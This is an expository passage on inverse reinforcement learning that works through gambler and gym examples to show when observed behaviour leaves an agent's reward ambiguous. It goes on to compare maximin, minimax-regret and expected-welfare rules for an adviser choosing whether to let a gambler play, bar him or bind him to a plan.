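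Rewards that differ only by shaping can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose the man from the first table now ends up back home half the times he sets off for the casino, because his taxi breaks down. With the first reward, he still sets off, and he stays once he reaches the casino. With the second, he gets 9 every time he sets off, even if he doesn't arrive, so once he reaches the casino, he leaves in order to set off again.

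The two men behave differently because the second gets his reward of 9 for setting off. If he got it only on arriving, he would act like the first man however unreliable the taxis were. Cao and colleagues recall a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping of this kind, which depends on the state he reaches, preserves the best behaviour whatever the odds. Theorems about several environments therefore assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action.

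Under that assumption, Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine a noisy agent's reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a way to see when two environments aren't different enough. The reward stays ambiguous if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward, and that new reward differs from the true one by more than a constant.

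Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show how to calculate this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the discount factors and the chances of moving between states into a matrix, and prove that the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. For the man with the taxis, n is 2 and the rank is 3, so watching him with both reliable and unreliable taxis is enough to determine his rewards up to a constant. Watching two people with different patience would also work here, but we would have to know that they had the same rewards.

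Changing the odds also lets us tell C from the man who likes losing money. If each bet wins 45% of the time, C leaves after a win 86% of the time, and the man who likes losing leaves 69% of the time. We didn't need noise when we varied the odds earlier, because the exact point at which a gambler switches also shows how strongly he prefers one option.

In practice, the environments may be too similar to distinguish the two men. If C bets on red at a roulette wheel with one zero, he leaves after a win 83% of the time, while the other man does so 78% of the time. We would need to watch more than 600 winning evenings to tell them apart reliably. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can greatly change the inferred reward.

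Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes something that the person's actions don't affect, such as the weather, part of the reward stays hidden however many environments we use. A gambler may love rain, but his choices can't reveal it because they don't affect how much it rains. They also give conditions under which data from several environments are enough to find the best behaviour in a new one, even if the reward remains ambiguous.

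### A naive man with a gym membership

Suppose the observer knows the man is naive. Skalse and Abate work out what stays ambiguous in this case for people whose inconsistency comes from how they discount the future. In their gym example, the rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit, and each is divided by 1 + t when it is t steps away.

A naive man buys the gym membership but goes home instead of exercising, a resolute man buys it and exercises as planned, and a sophisticated man never buys it. If they discounted exponentially, by the same factor at every step, all three would follow the best plan.

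The naive man values an action at its immediate reward plus the value of the best plan from the next state, where he discounts the first reward as one step away, the second as two steps away, and so on. As before, buying at the start is worth 1 and exercising at the gym is worth −1. The noisy version of this man chooses between actions using the earlier formula, with these values in place of Q.

Two rewards differ by naive potential shaping if, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the value of every action by the same amount. Theorem 7 proves that a noisy naive agent's behaviour determines its reward only up to this kind of shaping. Unlike ordinary potential shaping, naive potential shaping has no simple formula, because a naive agent's value in one state isn't computed from its values in the next. Skalse and Abate construct the new rewards by working backwards, which is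 possible when the number of steps is limited.

We can do this for the gym by first changing the benefit from 30 to −6, so that exercise leads to something unpleasant. He has no choice to make at that point, so his behaviour can't reveal the change.

- At the gym, exercising must still be worth −1. The −6 is one step away and counts as −3, so exercising needs an immediate reward of 2.
- At the start, buying must still be worth 1. The best plan once he has the membership is now to go home, which is worth 0. Exercising would be worth 2/2 − 6/3 = −1. Buying therefore needs an immediate reward of 1.

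The naive man behaves exactly the same with both rewards, noise included. With the original reward, he dislikes paying, plans to exercise and changes his mind, whereas with the new one he enjoys buying memberships, never means to exercise and does what he planned. We saw earlier that an observer who assumes naivety can infer that the man hoped to exercise, but the observer doesn't have to infer this, even knowing exactly how the man discounts.

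The two rewards can lead to different behaviour in other people:

| Decision rule | With the original reward | With the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys, then goes home | Buys, then goes home |
| Resolute, same discounting | Buys and exercises | Buys, then goes home |
| Sophisticated, same discounting | Stays at home | Buys, then goes home |
| Time-consistent, no discounting | Buys and exercises | Buys, then goes home |

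A helper might watch the naive man, infer his reward, and then plan for him without discounting. The helper would get him to exercise if it inferred the original reward, but would buy him a membership and let him stay home if it inferred the new one.

Theorems 8 and 9 show that this kind of failure is common. They compare two people, each of whom may be resolute, naive or sophisticated. Theorem 8 shows that if the two discount differently at any relevant delay, then in some environment the first person's behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous to predict the second's. Theorem 9 shows the same for almost every environment with a limited number of steps, if the two discount differently over a single step. Both theorems also cover a time-consistent planner, for whom some of the possible rewards lead to different best behaviour.

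The proof of Theorem 9 moves reward from one step to another. Suppose we add 18 to the reward for entering a state and subtract 36 from the reward for leaving it one step later. These changes cancel out for a person who halves rewards one step away, but leave a person who doesn't discount 18 worse off. We made the same change in the gym example when we raised the reward for exercising from −16 to 2 and lowered the later benefit from 30 to −6.

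The theorems don't cover the resolute and sophisticated rows of the table, because those men discount the same way as the naive man. The example shows ambiguity can matter in those cases too. Skalse and Abate prove a version of Theorem 7 for sophisticated people, but leave open the exact ambiguity for resolute people. A resolute man's choice can depend on how long ago he made his plan, but the reward in their model can't depend on time.

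### From discounting to probability weighting

Gambler N is naive too, but these theorems don't apply to him because they cover people who discount future rewards, not people who weight probabilities. Skalse and Abate leave prospect theory to future work.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) uses cumulative prospect theory to learn rewards from people's choices between pairs of robot behaviours with uncertain results. It points out that methods based on expected utility can fail to separate what people value from how they weight uncertainty. But it models single choices between gambles, not a series of choices like N's, so applying it to N is reasoning by analogy, not a proof.

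Some of the argument seems to carry over to N, who also recalculates the value of each option at every position. If he chose noisily between playing and leaving, his behaviour would reveal the difference between the two values at each position, but not their overall level.

Working backwards also seems to succeed if we allow position rewards and know N's weighting function. In the two-round casino, we could set the rewards for finishing $2 up, level or $2 down at 1, 0 or −1. To keep N's choices equally likely, leaving after one round must be worth 0.67 when he is $1 up and −0.73 when he is $1 down, and staying out must be worth −0.08. We can always choose these numbers, because the reward for leaving at a position doesn't affect the value of playing on from there.

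The shaping formula doesn't carry over to N. It relies on the value of a gamble rising by the same amount as the value of every outcome. This is true of ordinary averages, and *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that prospect theory gives an ordinary average when neither money nor probability is distorted. It isn't true for N. The plan he likes best at the entrance is worth 0.093 to him. Adding 2 to the value of each of its outcomes makes it worth 1.742, not 2.093, because his losses become gains and get different weights.

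For the same reason, we may learn something about N from a fair casino that we can't learn about C. We could add any amount per dollar to C's utility without changing his choices, because a fair bet adds nothing to his winnings on average. But N's *weighted* average isn't zero. If we add 1 per dollar to his values, then after a win, the value of leaving rises by 1, while the value of playing on rises by only 0.354 × 2 = 0.707. This would change his choices, so we can learn something from them about how much he values money.

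An observer who knows that N weights probabilities, but not by how much, also faces a difficulty that doesn't arise with discounting. After a win, the value of playing on is 2^α × w(1/2), and many combinations of α and w give the same product. N has α = 0.95 and weights chances of 1/2 and 1/4 as 0.354 and 0.268. Another naive gambler might have α = 0.77 and weights of 0.400 and 0.336. He cares less than N about the second dollar but gives more weight to the chance of winning it. If both have λ = 1.2, they make the same choices equally often at every position in the fair two-round casino.

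The observer could rule out the second gambler by assuming that Tversky and Kahneman's formula for w is correct, since no value of δ gives both of that gambler's weights. Without that assumption, the observer would need different bets. A single fair $1 bet could in principle separate the two gamblers, since it is worth −0.071 to N and −0.080 to the second gambler. But with the noise we assumed for C, N would take the bet 41% of the time and the second gambler would take it 40% of the time.

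## Choosing for the gambler when both explanations fit

An adviser, a regulator or a software assistant may have to act on a gambler's record before anyone can ask about his plans or change his odds. Suppose the record comes from the fair two-round casino with $1 bets, and the adviser is sure the gambler is either N or C. The adviser can let him play freely, bar him from entering, or let him in but bind him to stop after a loss and play on after a win. Binding makes N follow the plan he makes at the entrance, but it forces the plan C likes least on him.

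### What each action is worth

At the entrance, N's actual play is worth −0.268 to him and C's is worth +0.076. We can't compare these numbers directly, because each man has his own scale, but we can compare the sums of money they stand for. If a gamble has value V, the sure sum x that he would find exactly as good is

x = V^(1/α) if V ≥ 0

x = −(−V/λ)^(1/α) if V < 0.

For N's play, this gives −(0.268/1.2)^(1/0.95) = −0.206. By his preferences at the entrance, the evening ahead is as bad as losing 21 cents. C's play gives 0.076² = 0.006, a gain of about half a cent.

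The table does the same for all three actions. An action's regret is how much worse it is than the best of the three for the same man, calculated before rounding.

| Action | Worth to N | Worth to C | Regret if he is N | Regret if he is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let him play freely | −$0.206 | +$0.006 | $0.289 | 0 |
| Bar entry | 0 | 0 | $0.082 | $0.006 |
| Bind him | +$0.082 | −$0.042 | 0 | $0.048 |

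N's regret of 29 cents has two parts, which Heimer and colleagues distinguish in their welfare analysis. He loses 21 cents by entering a casino he would have avoided if he had foreseen how he would play, and he misses out on another 8 cents because nobody offers to hold him to his plan.

No action is best for both men. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes three ways of choosing when the data leave several theories standing, and here they don't agree:

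- **Maximin** picks the action with the best worst outcome. That is barring entry, which can't leave either man worse off than zero.
- **Minimax regret** picks the action with the smallest worst regret. That is binding, at 4.8 cents.
- **Expected welfare** needs a probability p that the gambler is N. Letting him play is best if p is below 2.7%, barring entry is best from there up to about 34%, and binding is best above that.

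We can't estimate p from the record, because N and C predict the same record, but we might be able to estimate it from evidence about other people. Most people who set limits in Heimer and colleagues' main experiment planned in the direction N predicts, which suggests a p well above 34%, although they were playing a much longer game.

Manski also shows that a planner responsible for many people may do better by dividing them between two treatments. If 100 gamblers all have the same unknown type, binding 62 and barring 38 cuts the worst average regret to 3.2 cents. But the planner would have to explain to gamblers with identical records why only some of them may play.

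All three methods value a cent to N the same as a cent to C. If we had compared the original prospect-theory and utility values instead, barring entry would have had the smallest worst-case regret.

### Which of N's preferences should count

We have judged N by what he wants at the entrance, but he wants something else after the first bet. If he has won, he would rather keep his $1 than play on, which he then values at 67 cents. If he has lost, he would rather play on than go home $1 down, because playing on then seems only as bad as a sure loss of 67 cents. Free play gives him what he then wants in both cases, and by these valuations it averages (1 − 0.67)/2, or about 17 cents. Binding gives him the opposite and averages about minus 17 cents.

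A third possibility is to keep N's attitude to gains and losses but treat probability weighting as an error.

| Standard for judging N | Play freely | Bar entry | Bind | Smallest worst regret, with C as the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His preferences at the entrance | −$0.206 | 0 | +$0.082 | Bind |
| His preferences after the first bet | +$0.165 | 0 | −$0.165 | Play freely |
| His values with true probabilities | −$0.057 | 0 | −$0.086 | Bar entry |

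Each standard leads to a different action, although N's behaviour is the same. Under the second standard, the adviser doesn't need to know whether the gambler is N or C, since both do best when left alone.

Heimer and colleagues argue for judging gamblers' welfare by their plans. They accept that neither plans nor play is obviously the right standard, since psychological quirks may drive both, so they look for a preference that stays the same when they present the choice differently. They find one in their study of limits set after the first bet, where people still planned to stop sooner after losses. They conclude that the plan is the better guide to welfare and that departing from it in later play leaves gamblers worse off.

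This evidence is useful but doesn't settle N's case. The people in that study had many rounds left in which to carry out a new plan. In the two-round casino, only one even bet remains after the first, so N can't make such a plan and would give the same answer however we asked the question.

C's preferences are open to challenge too. In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2026) study German workers' retirement decisions and show that which welfare effects should count depends on whether judging outcomes against a reference point is a bias. N and C both measure their winnings against the money they brought in. If that is a bias, and every dollar should count equally, all three actions are worth zero in a fair casino. On a roulette wheel with two zeros, either way of playing loses about 8 cents on average, so barring entry would be best for both men.

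### Which time-consistent rival to allow for

Many time-consistent gamblers besides C would leave the same record as N. Here are four of them. For the last two, we assume that utility is linear between whole dollars. We judge N by his preferences at the entrance.

| Rival | Utility of −$2, −$1, $1, $2 | Play freely | Bind | Smallest worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The imitator fitted to N's odds | −1.245, −1.030, 1, 1.209 | +$0.002 | −$0.003 | Bind |
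| Gambler C | −1.697, −1.2, 1, 1.414 | +$0.006 | −$0.042 | Bind |
| A man with gentler curves | −1.5, −1, 1, 1.5 | +$0.125 | −$0.125 | Bar entry |
| A man who minds losses less | −0.8, −0.7, 1, 1.1 | +$0.300 | −$0.107 | Play freely |

Binding looked cheap because C barely cares whether he gambles. But the last man values his evening at 30 cents, so barring him costs slightly more than letting N play, and binding him costs even more.

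If the adviser allows for all four, free play has the smallest worst regret. A time-consistent gambler left alone does what is best for him, so free play has no regret for any gambler of this kind. Its worst regret stays at the 29 cents for N, however many time-consistent rivals we add. Adding rivals can raise the worst regret of the other two actions but never lower it. An adviser can therefore justify stepping in by considering only C, or justify leaving people alone by adding enough rivals who enjoy what they are doing.

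In both models, every sure-money figure grows in proportion to the stake, so $100 bets would cost N $20.60 without changing which action is best. But the cost of carrying out the action may not grow in proportion, so the size of the bets can still affect the choice. With C as the rival and $1 bets, binding loses its advantage over barring if enforcement costs more than 1.7 cents. Enjoyment favors binding, and both men would rather be bound than barred if an evening's play brings pleasure worth more than about 4 cents.

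### What carries over from work on robust choice

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour face the adviser's problem on a larger scale. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) gather every reward that fits the data into a "feasible set" and choose the action whose worst-case loss across that set is smallest. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the decision. For our adviser, whose only candidates are N and C, it is 4.8 cents.

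Most existing methods pick one reward that fits and treat it as true. An adviser who picked C this way would let the gambler play and risk six times as much. Lazzati and Metelli give an example that estimates how strongly someone prefers one way of moving along a road to another. The robust answer there is wrong by at most 0.82, but an answer based on an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by 1.64.

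These guarantees hold only if the true reward is in the set. If the set contained every reward and its opposite, the adviser would risk at least half of the largest possible regret, as in the earlier result. A second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), points out that the feasible set is usually unbounded, so a worst-case method must limit the rewards, and that nobody knows what bias a given limit introduces. Our four rivals show how much the limit can matter.

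Averaging over the set doesn't avoid the problem. Lazzati and Metelli show that a popular prior, which gives equal weight to every reward within fixed bounds, makes some behaviours more likely than others before we see any data. Setting p to 50% just because we have named two kinds of gambler would be equally arbitrary.

The case for minimising regret over maximin is stronger. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares the two when training language models on a reward estimated from human ratings, using a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. Guarding against the worst regret reached a peak gold score of 1.43, while guarding against the worst value reached 0.79, less than the 1.20 and 1.27 of two standard methods that guarded against neither. Guarding against the worst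 value can discard the estimated reward's information about which answers are better, much as our adviser bars everyone because someone might lose.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about a simulated mouse that should look for cheese but may learn to run to the corner where the cheese usually is. Training for the best average score can leave this mistake in place if the cheese is rarely anywhere else. They prove that training to minimise the worst-case regret limits the reward lost to this mistake, and show that maximin can fail when some mazes offer little reward even to a perfect mouse. But they assume that the trainer knows the right reward and is uncertain only about the maze, so we can't use their theorem to choose between N and C.

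Regulators usually face a mixture of people. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) study a planner who can impose one of two treatments or let people choose. If each treatment would succeed for half the population, imposing either one gives a success rate of 50%. Letting people choose could give anything from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the treatments suit the same people and how well people choose. Manski and Sheshinski warn that planners rarely know enough to find the best policy.

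They also discuss "asymmetric paternalism", a proposal to favour rules that greatly help people who make mistakes while doing little or no harm to everyone else. Binding arguably qualifies, since it leaves N 29 cents better off than free play and C only 5 cents worse off. It would be harder to defend for the last man in our table, who would lose 41 cents.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) finds a similarly uneven effect when software recommends activities to agents with five different ways of deciding. Standard recommendations made the utility maximisers worse off on average. Versions that could withhold a recommendation, including one with a ceiling on regret, had positive effects, and they most helped prospect-theory agents and those who settle for a good enough option. Withholding makes sense there because people then carry on as before, but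 for N that is the worst of the three actions.

### Which observation to buy

Extra data are worth collecting only if they could change the action. Regan and Boutilier (2012) use this idea in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* to decide which questions to ask about an unknown reward. They focus on the parts of the reward that affect either the current best policy or the policy that could outperform it by the most, and stop when that largest possible shortfall, the maximum regret, is acceptable. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, they found a provably best policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, even though about two-thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained.

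The adviser can proceed in the same way:

1. **Choose the standard for judging N.** No bet can do this. If his preferences after the first bet count, let him play. If weighting is an error, bar entry, which costs C only half a cent. If his preferences at the entrance count, go on to the next step.
2. **Discard questions that N and C would answer alike.** Watching more evenings in the same casino is worth nothing, and so is asking what they would pay to be bound, since neither would pay anything.
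3. **Price a question that separates them.** With C as the only rival, a truthful statement of the gambler's plan is worth 1.3 cents per $1 bet if p is 10%, 3.2 cents at the 34% threshold, 2.4 cents at 50% and 0.5 cents at 90%.
4. **Allow for wrong answers.** Suppose p is 50% and each man misstates his plan one time in ten. If the gambler states C's plan, p falls to 10%, so the adviser should switch from binding to barring, but not to free play. The question is now worth 1.5 cents.
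5. **Let him choose the binding plan, if the casino can enforce it.** As we saw, each man will choose the plan he makes at the entrance. The evening is then worth 8.2 cents to N and 0.6 cents to C, before any cost of enforcement, so neither man has any regret. The adviser doesn't need to know C's utility either, because any time-consistent gambler will choose the plan that suits him best.
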